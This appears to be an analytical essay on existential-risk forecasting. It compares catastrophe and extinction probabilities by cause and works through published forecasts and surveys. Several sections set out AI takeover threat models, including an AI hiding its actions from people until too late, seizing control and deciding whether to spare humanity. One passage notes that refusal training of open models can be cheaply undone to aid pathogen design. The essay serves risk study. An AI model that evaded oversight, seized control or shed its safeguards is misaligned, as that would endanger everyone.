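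None of these obstacles is absolute. European diseases killed 98% of the Western Abenaki, a Native American people, and a disease wiped out a species of rat on Christmas Island. Some known diseases, if untreated, kill almost everyone they infect, and others have reached nearly every human community, though no single disease does both. Millett and Snyder-Beattie worry that people could deliberately combine such traits. A few people would want to. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, for example, sought biological weapons to cause human extinction.

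The survivor argument still applies. Vermeer notes in Scientific American that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. Vermeer's team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably kill close to 100% of people, but that an attacker would still have to find a way to kill communities that had isolated themselves. A terrorist group would find this very hard, since its own members would be dying too.

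Millett and Snyder-Beattie allow for survivors by assuming that only 10% of attacks that kill more than 5 billion people lead to extinction. Under their power law for terrorism, an attack that kills at least 800 million is 2.5 times as likely as one that kills at least 5 billion. Multiplying 2.5 by 10 gives a ratio of catastrophe to extinction of 25. The same calculation for biological warfare gives about 21. The 10% is a guess, but some allowance for survivors is clearly necessary.

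Forecasts from the 2022 tournament lead to a similar range. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* calculates from them that an engineered pandemic that kills at least 1% of humanity has a 0.2% chance of ending in extinction on the superforecasters' figures and a 3.9% chance on the experts'. If pandemics that kill at least 10% are three to ten times rarer, their chance of ending in extinction is 0.6% to 2% for the superforecasters and 12% to 39% for the experts.

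### The case that AI takeover would leave nobody

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply to Vermeer's team, argues that whoever controls a population can easily kill it, even with simple technology, as many genocides have shown. An AI system that had taken over the world would also have no reason to hurry, and could wait ten years to attack an island that escaped the first attack.

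Vermeer's team thought that an AI system would find it very difficult to cause human extinction and would need four things to do so: the goal of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to win human help and hide its actions until it was too late, and the ability to keep running without people. A system that had already taken over would have the second, would no longer need the third, and would probably have the fourth or be able to build it. Whether it then caused extinction would depend mostly on its goals. The difficulty of killing everyone is therefore a good reason to give AI-caused extinction a low probability, but a much weaker reason to expect survivors after a takeover.

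According to Steinhardt, predators and pathogens rarely wipe out the species they depend on, because predators starve when prey becomes scarce and pathogens run out of hosts. The exceptions are usually new arrivals that don't depend on the species they are killing. Humans could hunt large mammals to extinction because they had other things to eat. An AI system with its own power plants and factories would also not depend on humans.

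Humans have not exterminated most species. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects estimates of the share of species that die out because a much more capable one arises. They range from zero to 67%, with a weighted average of about 7%. The highest figures come from large animals that disappeared soon after humans arrived. These animals may be the closest comparison to humans facing AI, since they competed with us for space and were worth hunting. Nobody knows whether an AI system would treat humans more like those animals or like the species that survived.

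An AI system might kill everyone as a side effect of what it does. If it covered the planet with factories and power plants, it could boil the oceans with waste heat or destroy the ecosystems that people need to survive. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky state their conclusion in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Timothy Gowers, a mathematician from outside the field, writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he found the book better than he expected but is still far too uncertain to argue for a particular view of the risk.

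### The case that many people would survive a takeover

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, agrees that an AI system with complete power and no reason to keep people alive would end up killing them all. But he thinks it would probably have such a reason. He guesses that an AI takeover would kill about half of the people alive at the time, on average, and would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction.

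The argument depends on the AI system giving up very little by sparing us. Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans alive would delay the system's industrial expansion by less than a year, and probably by less than a month, so it would lose less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach in space. Even a very slight preference for human survival could therefore be enough for the system to spare us. The system might acquire that preference in training, or it might spare us because it expects to trade with aliens who care what happened to us.

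Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI system would have at least a slight preference for keeping humans alive at about 85%. That preference might not help if the system is impatient, is racing other AI systems, or never acts on so minor a priority. Allowing for these problems, Greenblatt estimates a 15% chance of extinction through industrial expansion. The possibility that an AI system actively wants to kill people adds about 4 percentage points. The fight for control adds about 5 more, since killing people might make it easier for the system to win or stay in power.

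The 85% figure matters most here, and it is easy to dispute. One reader put the chance of an AI system caring about us even a little at no more than 10% to 15%, arguing that developers who had managed to make it care about real human beings would probably have prevented the takeover too. On this view, about 85% or more of takeovers would end in extinction, at least if the system expanded its industry without limit, and the ratio would be 1.2 or lower.

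Others think an AI takeover might kill almost no one or everyone, but would rarely kill half of humanity and leave the rest in peace. People who saw the oceans start to boil would fight back, so an AI system willing to kill billions would have a reason to kill everyone. If so, the ratio is close to 1 even if most takeovers kill almost no one, because a takeover that kills fewer than 10% of people doesn't count as a catastrophe.

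### Turning Greenblatt's estimate into a ratio

Greenblatt's 25% is the chance of extinction given an AI takeover, not given a catastrophe, so dividing 1 by it does not give the ratio of catastrophe probability to extinction probability. Some takeovers would kill hardly anyone and so would not count as catastrophes. The chance of extinction is therefore higher than 25% for the takeovers that would.

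Greenblatt doesn't say how many takeovers would kill more than 10% of humanity, but his other figures set limits. In the 75% of takeovers without extinction, about 35% of people die on average. To reach that average, at least 28% of these takeovers must kill more than a tenth of humanity, even if each one kills nearly everybody. The chance of a catastrophe given a takeover is then at least

25% + 75% × 28% = 46%

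and at most 100%. Dividing by 25% gives a ratio between 1.8 and 4. If two-thirds of takeovers were catastrophes, it would be 2.7.

The ratio could be higher for forecasts with an earlier deadline. Greenblatt counts extinctions up to 300 years after a takeover. He expects most of the deaths within a few years, but thinks full extinction could take considerably longer. If a third of the extinctions came after 2100, the ratio for a forecast ending in that year would rise from 2.7 to 4. Failed takeovers would raise it further, because an AI system might start a pandemic that kills a fifth of humanity but fail to take control.

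A broader definition of extinction could lower the ratio. Greenblatt counts an outcome as extinction only if every human dies, while the tournament's limit is 5,000 survivors. If an AI system destroyed the biosphere but kept a thousand people alive in a shelter, that would be extinction under the tournament's definition but not under Greenblatt's. The difference matters more for AI takeover than for war or disease, because an AI system might deliberately keep so few people alive.

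### Benchmarks for each cause

The table gives plausible ranges for forecasts that use the 10% threshold and a deadline of 2100. These ranges are rough judgments based on the evidence above, and a forecaster with a good argument could go outside them.

| Cause of the catastrophe | Extinction, given a catastrophe | Ratio | What the range rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic or famine | 0.05–1% | 100–2,000 | Partly data: historical disasters and the fossil record, though both need extrapolation |
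| Nuclear war | 0.1–3% | 30–1,000 | Mostly judgment: the size of nuclear arsenals is known, but how survivors would cope is not |
| Engineered pandemic | 1–20% | 5–100 | Judgment: no such pandemic has happened, and experts disagree with superforecasters |
| AI takeover, including failed attempts | 15–90% | 1.1–7 | Judgment alone: the answer depends mainly on what the AI system would want |
| Any cause, using a simple power law | 10–39% | 2.6–10 | Data on much smaller disasters; almost certainly too low a ratio for war and natural disease |

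## What the ratio reveals about the dangers a forecaster has in mind

Few forecasters worry about only one kind of disaster. Someone who fears both nuclear war and AI takeover will have a ratio between the two benchmarks, depending on how likely they think each disaster is. A reader who sees only the ratio can try to estimate from it how much of the danger the forecaster attributes to takeover.

### How several causes produce one ratio

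Suppose a forecaster assigns every possible catastrophe to exactly one main cause. Each cause adds something to the probability of extinction, namely the probability that it produces a catastrophe times the chance that such a catastrophe kills everyone. Adding up these amounts and dividing by the total probability of catastrophe gives

1 ÷ ratio = s₁ × e₁ + s₂ × e₂ + s₃ × e₃ + …

Here s is a cause's share of the total catastrophe probability, and e is its conditional extinction probability, or deadliness. The forecaster who split a 10% chance of catastrophe between AI takeovers and other disasters used this formula. The sum 30% × 50% + 70% × 1% is 15.7%, so the ratio is about 6.4.

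The shares add up to 100%, so the right-hand side is a weighted average, which can't be higher than its highest component. At least one cause must therefore have a deadliness of 1 ÷ ratio or more. Ada's ratio is 1.2, so she must think some disaster would kill everyone at least 83% of the time. This follows from the ratio alone, but the ratio doesn't identify the disaster.

Assigning each catastrophe to one cause can be difficult. One Samotsvety forecaster put the chance of a war that kills a million people in a year at about 60% if superintelligent AI arrives within ten years and 25% if it doesn't. The forecaster noted that a takeover by misaligned AI might be hard to classify. If a forecaster counts a war started by an AI system under both war and takeover, the shares add up to more than 100% and the formula gives a ratio that is too low.

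### Solving for takeover's share

The simplest version has two causes, AI takeover and everything else. If t is takeover's share of the catastrophe probability, then

1 ÷ ratio = t × e(takeover) + (1 − t) × e(other)

Solving for t gives

t = (1 ÷ ratio − e(other)) ÷ (e(takeover) − e(other))

Takeover's share of the extinction probability is t × e(takeover) × ratio.

Suppose that 50% of takeover catastrophes would end in extinction, but only 2% of other catastrophes would. A ratio of 4 means that 25% of all catastrophes would end in extinction, so takeover's share of catastrophe is (25% − 2%) ÷ (50% − 2%), or about 48%. Its share of extinction is 48% × 50% × 4, or about 96%. The table gives the results for other ratios.

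| Ratio | Takeover's share of catastrophe probability | Takeover's share of extinction probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 48% | 96% |
| 9 | 19% | 85% |
| 40 | 1% | 21% |

On these assumptions, the ratio can't be below 2, where takeover causes every catastrophe, or above 50, where it causes none.

Takeover can therefore account for most of the extinction risk but less than half of the catastrophe risk. Suppose a forecaster puts catastrophe at 18% and extinction at 2%, a ratio of 9. Takeover accounts for only 3.4 of the 18 percentage points of catastrophe, but 1.7 of the 2 points of extinction. If catastrophes with survivors kill a fifth of humanity on average, takeover accounts for about 160 million expected deaths and the other causes for about 250 million. If all these disasters were equally easy to prevent, working on takeover would reduce extinction risk the most, but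 working on wars and pandemics would save more lives.

Ben could think a deadly takeover is more likely than Ada does, even though his ratio of 10 is much higher than hers and he seems to fear terrorists and wars. On the same assumptions, takeover would account for about 8 of the 50 percentage points that Ben assigns to catastrophe. Ada assigns only 6% to catastrophes of every kind.

### How much depends on the assumptions

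If only 25% of takeover catastrophes end in extinction, a ratio of 4 means that takeover is the only cause of catastrophe. A ratio of 2 is impossible, because takeover would have to account for 209% of catastrophe risk. A reader who accepts the 25% figure can conclude only that a forecaster with a ratio of 2 thinks takeover or something else is deadlier than the reader does.

The next table shows what a ratio of 9 would mean under several assumptions about deadliness.

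| Takeover catastrophes that end in extinction | Other catastrophes that end in extinction | Takeover's share of catastrophe | Takeover's share of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 10% | 84% |
| 50% | 2% | 19% | 85% |
| 25% | 2% | 40% | 89% |
| 15% | 2% | 70% | 95% |
| 50% | 10% | 3% | 13% |

Takeover's share of catastrophe depends heavily on how deadly takeover is. Its share of extinction hardly does, but it falls from 85% to 13% when the deadliness of the other causes rises from 2% to 10%. This is because the other causes can't account for more than e(other) × ratio of the extinction probability, even if they produce every catastrophe. It follows that

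takeover's share of extinction ≥ 1 − e(other) × ratio

If the ratio is 4 and catastrophes from causes other than takeover have a 2% chance of leading to extinction, takeover accounts for at least 92% of extinction risk, however deadly takeover itself is. That minimum falls to 60% if the chance for the other causes is 10%, and to zero if it is 25%.

The claim that a low ratio points to takeover is therefore right about extinction risk, as long as the forecaster thinks nothing else is likely to kill everyone. Readers usually have to guess whether the forecaster thinks this. Even with two causes, the ratio depends on three beliefs: takeover's share of catastrophe risk, how likely a takeover catastrophe is to kill everyone, and how likely any other catastrophe is to do so. Readers can't work out each belief from the ratio alone. With five causes, the ratio would depend on nine such beliefs.

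### Why a low ratio often does mean takeover

There are good reasons to think most disasters would leave survivors, and a forecaster who accepts those reasons needs to explain why everyone would die. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that none of the routes to extinction his team examined could happen by accident. One involved industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. A few hundred megatons, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, would leave nowhere on Earth cool enough to live. But someone would have to organize the production and hide it from international monitors. Even after society began to collapse, someone would still have to kill the last people.

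A low ratio therefore suggests a danger that would continue after most people had died, as an AI takeover could.

*John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, includes a forecast of this type. Levin gives a 29% chance of extinction or a tiny remnant of humans living as if in a zoo, an 8% chance that superintelligent AI kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. If the zoo counts as extinction, the ratio is at most (29 + 8) ÷ 29, or about 1.3.

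Levin compares takeover to airliner accidents to explain why the middle range is so unlikely. Most accidents kill nobody, roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill about half of the passengers, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles would do that. Levin thinks that, similarly, only a narrow range of abilities and intentions would lead an AI system to kill half of humanity. Defences also tend to fail suddenly. Hospitals keep deaths in a pandemic low until too many patients arrive, and an army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses.

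Levin calls the airliner analogy loose, and it is probably too loose to support a figure as low as 8%. Passengers in a crash all go through it within seconds, but a takeover could last for years and affect some countries long before others. The point about defences is stronger, though it applies mainly to an AI system that is trying to kill people.

### Low ratios without takeover

Someone who fears an engineered pathogen that kills everyone will also have a low ratio. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger from artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the power it would give people, whether or not any AI system escapes control. Nielsen worries about a "recipe for ruin", a cheap, easily made technology that could end humanity or kill more than 90% of people.

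In Nielsen's main example, a member of a doomsday cult asks an AI system to design a virus that spreads like measles, kills like Ebola, can be passed on by people without symptoms, as Covid can, and evades vaccines. AI companies can train their models to refuse such requests, but others can undo that training. The biologist Kevin Esvelt spent only a few hundred dollars to make an open model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents.

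Another possible danger is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in normal bacteria. Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* explains that immune systems might fail to respond to them, and that the viruses and amoebae that attack normal bacteria probably wouldn't recognize them either. Nielsen notes that some scientists expect such bacteria to spread unchecked and cause a mass extinction of many species. The main reason to expect survivors of a pandemic is that some people would be isolated, but avoiding infected people would do little good if the bacteria were also in the soil, crops and animals.

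Suppose that Kit has the same figures as Ada, 6% for catastrophe and 5% for extinction, but attributes all of the risk to mirror bacteria. Their ratios are therefore the same, but they want very different policies. Kit would fund controls on laboratories and biological equipment rather than alignment research, and might agree with Nielsen that much alignment work makes things worse because it speeds up dangerous capabilities without making the world less vulnerable to them.

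Nielsen gives no probabilities, so a forecaster with this worry could also report a high ratio. A technology that killed 90% of people would meet Nielsen's definition of a recipe for ruin but leave about 800 million alive.

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* (2023), an entry in a contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gives a forecast with a low ratio in which takeover-style risks don't dominate. The essay assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as humans at most tasks, arrives by 2070. It separates catastrophes in which people lose control of an AGI system from other catastrophes that AGI helps cause, such as nuclear wars and engineered pandemics.

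| Type of AGI-related catastrophe | Any catastrophe | Unrecoverable catastrophe | Share that is unrecoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 9.1% | 5.7% | 63% |
| Other | 16.9% | 6.0% | 36% |
| Total | 26.0% | 11.7% | 45% |

"Unrecoverable" outcomes include permanent dystopias and collapses as well as extinction, but the formula works for any subset of catastrophes. The essay's ratio of all catastrophes to unrecoverable ones is 2.2. A reader who assumed a deadliness of 50% for loss of control and 2% for other catastrophes would infer that loss of control makes up 90% of catastrophe risk and over 99% of unrecoverable risk. The essay's shares are 35% and 49%.

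The inference fails mostly because the essay considers 36% of the other catastrophes unrecoverable, not 2%. Some of that gap comes from the wider definition, and the figure for extinction alone would probably be much lower. The essay also counts mixed cases as loss of control, such as a nuclear war that happens because a misaligned AGI system damaged people's judgment. If it counted them as war, loss of control would have an even smaller share.

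### High ratios with takeover

A forecaster with a high ratio may still be worried about AI takeover. Suppose Jun puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%, all of it from takeover, and expects one in 20 of these catastrophes to end in extinction, which gives a ratio of 20. Jun thinks the AI system would kill billions of people while seizing power, then leave the survivors alone because they no longer posed a threat. A reader who assumed that half of takeover catastrophes end in extinction would conclude that takeover makes up about 6% of Jun's catastrophe risk, rather than all of it.

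Jun's view is more extreme than that of Greenblatt at Redwood Research, whose estimates imply a ratio between about 2 and 4. But the two would agree on the main danger, and a reader who went only by the ratio would group Jun with people who fear nuclear war.

The ratio also doesn't reflect the risk of an AI takeover that kills few people. If Dan raised his probability of such a takeover from 9% to 60%, he would be predicting that humanity will probably lose control of its future, but his ratio would still be 12. Similarly, Levin's 63% chance of few deaths could include both worlds where humans stay in charge and worlds where AI systems rule gently.

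### Christiano's breakdown

In 2023, Paul Christiano estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover, made up of 15% for AI systems that humans build and 7% for later systems that AI builds. He also estimated a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Takeover accounts for 11 of these 20 percentage points. The other 9 come from causes such as more destructive wars or terrorism, which could follow directly from building AI or from the rapid change it brings.

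Christiano also gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within the same ten years. Subtracting the probability of the deaths from this 46% gives the middle row of the table.

| Outcome | From takeover | From other causes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most humans die | 11% | 9% | 20% |
| Most humans survive, but the future is irreversibly worse | 11% | 15% | 26% |
| Either | 22% | 24% | 46% |

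Someone looking for Christiano's p(doom) could quote 20%, 22% or 46%. Half of the takeover risk he estimates involves no mass death within ten years, so much of that risk might not count towards either number in a catastrophe-to-extinction ratio. Takeover, the danger he is best known for warning about, accounts for only slightly more than half of the probability he gives to mass death.

Christiano's breakdown doesn't include a total for extinction, so nobody can calculate the ratio from it. By "most humans" he meant more than half, a higher threshold than 10%. Still, the figures show how much the missing information matters. If half of the 11 points from takeover are extinction, takeover contributes 5.5 points. If the other causes, which total 9 points, end in extinction 2% of the time, they add about 0.2 points. The ratio of mass death to extinction would then be 20 ÷ 5.7, or about 3.5,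 and takeover would make up 97% of extinction risk.

Christiano seems to have meant something different. His breakdown labels the 9 points from other causes as extinction. He later said he had been imprecise, but that treating catastrophe and extinction as similar was roughly right. If all 9 points are extinction, total extinction risk is 14.5 points, the ratio falls to 1.4, and takeover's share of extinction risk falls to 38%. The ratio and takeover's share fall together, which is the opposite of what the simple rule predicts.

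None of these numbers deserves much weight. Christiano told readers to treat them as having "0.5 significant figures" and said that he might answer 33% one day and 66% another. The difference between 11% and 9% is too small to mean anything at that precision. The difference between 2% and nearly 100% for the deadliness of other causes is large enough to matter anyway, and one more question would have resolved it.

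### Questions to ask next

A reader who has a forecaster's two probabilities and wants to know what is behind them could ask:

1. What share of your catastrophe probability comes from AI takeover, including failed attempts?
2. What share of your extinction probability comes from AI takeover?
3. Apart from takeover, what is most likely to cause extinction, and how would it reach the last survivors?
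4. How likely is an AI takeover by the same date, whether or not anyone dies?
5. After a takeover, why would the AI system kill everyone, or why would it stop?

If there is time for only one question about takeover and extinction, it should be the second, because it asks directly for what people try to infer from a low ratio. With the answer to the first as well, a reader can calculate how deadly the forecaster thinks takeover is:

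e(takeover) = takeover's share of extinction ÷ (ratio × takeover's share of catastrophe)

Suppose the ratio is 5, and takeover makes up 30% of catastrophe risk and 60% of extinction risk. The deadliness of takeover is then 60% ÷ (5 × 30%), or 40%. The remaining causes make up 70% of catastrophe risk and 40% of extinction risk, so their deadliness is 40% ÷ (5 × 70%), or about 11%. This is well above the benchmark for nuclear war, so the forecaster is probably worried about an engineered pathogen. Asking the third question would check this guess and also separate Kit from Ada.

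Forecasters can estimate how much of the total catastrophe risk comes from AI, but their estimates depend on how fast they assume AI will progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, experts' median estimate of AI's share was 67% if AI progress is rapid and roughly 30% if it is slow. That share covers every AI-related catastrophe, including accidents and misuse, so it doesn't show which of these dangers a forecaster has in mind.

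The fourth question picks up bloodless takeovers. Dan would answer at least 9%, and Christiano's 22% is an answer to almost the same question.

The fifth question applies to forecasters who agree that takeover is the danger but give different ratios. Greenblatt argues that an AI system would probably spare people because doing so takes so few resources. That argument works best for a system that weighs tradeoffs sensibly, and Levin doubts that a rogue system would. When today's AI systems defy people, Levin writes, they have usually slipped into a hallucinatory, psychotic or deliberately malicious persona, and a more powerful system in that state might try to kill everyone even if doing so badly harmed its own interests. Researchers can study how AI systems behave when they disobey, so evidence could narrow this disagreement about the ratio before any catastrophe.

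## What published forecasts show when the ratio is worked out

Several surveys have asked the same people about both mass death and extinction, so readers can calculate a ratio even where the organizers did not. The organizers usually published medians instead of individual answers, and a ratio of medians may not match any single forecaster's ratio.

### The 2008 conference survey

In an informal survey at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk in July 2008, participants considered eight dangers. For each one, they gave separate estimates of the chance that it would kill at least a million people, at least a billion people, and everyone before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom published the medians in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008). A billion people was about 15% of humanity at the time, fairly close to the 10% threshold that later surveys use.

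| Danger | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | Ratio of medians (1 billion dead to extinction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 2 |
| Nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 2 |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 5 |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 7.5 |
| Nuclear war | 30% | 10% | 1% | 10 |
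| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 33 |
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 100 |

AI has the lowest ratio, followed by engineered disease, nuclear war and natural disease. The benchmarks for each cause are in the same order, though the ratio of 10 for nuclear war is well below the benchmark range of 30 to 1,000.

A person who gave all three AI figures would believe that half of the AI disasters that kill a million people go on to kill a billion, and that all of those go on to kill everyone. Perhaps few participants believed this, because the two medians of 5% may come from different people, and many people round small probabilities to 5% or 10%.

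Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, which may also have lowered the ratios. They note that some people may have left an answer blank to mean zero. If participants did this more often on the extinction questions than on the catastrophe questions, the extinction medians are too high relative to the catastrophe medians.

For wars and AI, the survey's questions also covered all deaths before 2100, without a five-year limit. Several wars spread over ninety years could add up to a billion deaths, so a five-year limit would probably have lowered the ratio for war. Respondents put the total risk of extinction at 19% but weren't asked for the total risk of a billion deaths, so there is no ratio for all causes together.

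### How the 2022 tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) produced a much more detailed set of forecasts. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part in its four stages. They made forecasts and wrote down their reasons, then worked in teams, read one another's arguments and revised their figures. Each team summarized the main arguments for higher and lower forecasts.

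Forecasters can't collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, and few people would wait until 2100 for any prize. For deadlines after 2030, the organizers therefore used reciprocal scoring, as Hadshar explains in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. They scored higher the closer those predictions were. The organizers also gave prizes for good written arguments.

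Reciprocal scoring rewards people for understanding the other participants, which may or may not make them better at predicting the future. High scorers tended to give lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. Superforecasters outscored experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group that has spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

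Karger and colleagues report that neither the experts nor the superforecasters materially changed the other group's views in four months of discussion. The experts were an unusual sample. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which cite the full report, 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement.

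### The tournament's AI forecasts

The table gives the medians for AI, with the tournament's thresholds of 10% dead for catastrophe and 5,000 survivors for extinction.

| Group and deadline | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio of medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2030 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 100 |
| Superforecasters, 2050 | 0.73% | 0.03% | 24 |
| Superforecasters, 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 5.6 |
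| AI experts, 2030 | 0.35% | 0.02% | 17.5 |
| AI experts, 2050 | 5% | 1.1% | 4.5 |
| AI experts, 2100 | 12% | 3% | 4 |

For 2100, the experts' extinction probability is about eight times the other group's, but the two groups' ratios are close. The experts' ratio of 4 means that 25% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, and the other group's ratio of 5.6 means that 18% would. The eightfold gap arises mainly because the experts think a catastrophe is 5.6 times as likely. They think a catastrophe would be only 1.4 times as likely to end in extinction. A reader who saw only the extinction figures might have assumed that the groups disagreed about whether anyone could survive a catastrophe.

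Neither group's medians suggest that AI catastrophes usually kill everyone. The blogger Scott Alexander infers in *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten) that the forecasters expected some AI disasters to kill many people but leave survivors. For example, humans might fight a war against AI systems and win. An AI system might help terrorists build a biological weapon but be unable to kill the rest of humanity. Or it might defeat humanity but let people live.

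The teams' written arguments support this reading. Several teams doubted that an AI system would bother to kill people who were no threat to it. One noted that about two million people live in the Sahara, and another argued that an AI system would have no more reason to exterminate remote tribes than to exterminate raccoons. Other teams described ways everyone could die without being hunted. They suggested that an AI system might remove oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metals from corroding, or cool the planet so that its computers ran better.

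Whether AI or nuclear war should take priority depends on whether one most wants to prevent catastrophe or extinction. The median superforecaster thought that a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

When the organizers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers between risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. But in the survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave nuclear war the most when they divided $50 billion in an imagined world with no existing spending on these risks. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI was underfunded at the time but deserved less money than nuclear risk overall. Either priority is defensible given the ratios, but the ratios don't explain why the answers changed with the question.

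### Nuclear war and disease

The experts in each row of the next table specialize in that row's danger, except in the last row, where they come from all fields. Each pair of figures gives catastrophe first and extinction second.

| Cause, by 2100 | Superforecasters | Ratio of medians | Experts | Ratio of medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13%, 0.38% | 5.6 | 12%, 3% | 4 |
| Nuclear weapons | 4%, 0.074% | 54 | 8%, 0.55% | 14.5 |
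| Engineered pathogens | 0.8%, 0.01% | 80 | 3%, 1% | 3 |
| Natural pathogens | 1%, 0.0018% | 560 | 0.85%, 0.01% | 85 |
| All causes | 9%, 1% | 9 | 20%, 6% | 3.3 |

The superforecasters' ratios for nuclear war and both kinds of pathogen fall within the benchmark ranges, while the experts' ratios are all lower. The benchmark for engineered pathogens is partly based on forecasts from the same tournament, so the superforecasters' agreement with it isn't independent support.

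The two groups disagree about different things depending on the cause. The table uses the medians for 2100 to split the experts' higher extinction figures into two factors.

| Cause | How many times as likely experts think a catastrophe is | How many times as deadly | How many times as likely extinction is |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5.6 | 1.4 | 7.9 |
| Nuclear weapons | 2 | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.8 | 27 | 100 |
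| Natural pathogens | 0.85 | 6.5 | 5.6 |

The groups mostly disagree about whether an AI catastrophe will happen, but for nuclear war and disease they mostly disagree about whether anyone would survive a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* suggests that the nuclear gap exists because people disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. Some participants thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global nuclear war would cause one. Some distrusted the climate models because many of the researchers who built them had campaigned for arms control.

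The biology experts' ratio for engineered pathogens is 3, lower than the AI experts' ratio of 4, so here too a low ratio does not necessarily indicate takeover. But only seven biology experts completed the final survey, so two or three people could have changed the ratio a lot.

The organizers' funders worried that discussing how pathogens could kill everyone might spread dangerous ideas. Participants therefore answered the disease questions, unlike the others, in surveys before and after the tournament and gave no reasons. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, compares the two surveys. The superforecasters' extinction figures for both kinds of pathogen fell about tenfold, while their catastrophe figures stayed within the same order of magnitude, so their ratios must have risen several times over in a few months.

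The ratio for all causes is hard to reconcile with the ratios for individual causes. The superforecasters' medians for AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural disasters add up to about 8% for catastrophe and 0.47% for extinction. Their medians for all causes were 9% and 1%. If one person had given all these figures, the remaining dangers would account for about 1.1 percentage points of catastrophe and 0.5 points of extinction. Their ratio would be about 2, so a catastrophe from one of them would be more likely to end in extinction than a catastrophe from AI. It's possible that no forecaster believed this, because medians don't have to add up. Some people may also have written 1% for total extinction because it is a round number commonly used to mean "unlikely".

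The tournament's results so far give little reason to prefer one group's ratios to the other's. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on them overall. Those questions covered subjects such as renewable energy and AI test scores, not how many people would survive a disaster.

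### Why the ratio falls as the deadline moves later

The superforecasters' ratio for AI falls from 100 for 2030 to 5.6 for 2100, and the experts' ratio falls from 17.5 to 4. The next table shows the same comparison for other causes and some smaller groups. All entries are ratios of medians.

| Cause and group | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, 88 superforecasters | 100 | 24 | 5.6 |
| AI, about 30 AI experts | 17.5 | 4.5 | 4 |
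| AI, the 16 superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores | 10 | 230 | 21 |
| AI, the 5 AI experts with the best reciprocal scores | 100 | 6 | 12.5 |
| Nuclear weapons, 88 superforecasters | 500 | 183 | 54 |
| Nuclear weapons, 13 nuclear experts | 50 | 28 | 14.5 |
| Nuclear weapons, 478 members of the public | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Natural disasters such as asteroid strikes, superforecasters | 6.5 | 11 | 12 |
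| All causes, superforecasters | 85 | 13 | 9 |

One possible explanation is that AI will become more dangerous. An AI system in 2030 might help someone start a pandemic or a war, but it might not be able to take over the world and kill every survivor, whereas a system in 2080 might. Takeover would then make up a larger share of catastrophe risk by 2100 than by 2050. If half of takeover catastrophes end in extinction and 2% of others do, the superforecasters' forecasts imply that takeover's share rises from about 4% by 2050 to 33% by 2100.

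The timing fits this explanation fairly well. The median expert expected an AI system to pass a demanding version of the Turing test in 2045, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2060. The experts' ratio has almost stopped falling by 2050, while the superforecasters' ratio is still falling quickly.

A survey after the tournament also shows that extinction forecasts depend on how capable people expect AI to become. When 78 superforecasters assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, their median probability of extinction was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. In the tournament, the same people's median for 2100 had been 0.225%. Experts went from 2% for 2100 in the tournament to 6% in the survey, and gave 7% for 2200. The survey's wording was slightly different from the tournament's. It also didn't ask how likely a catastrophe would be if AGI arrived, so we can't use it to work out how the ratio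 would change.

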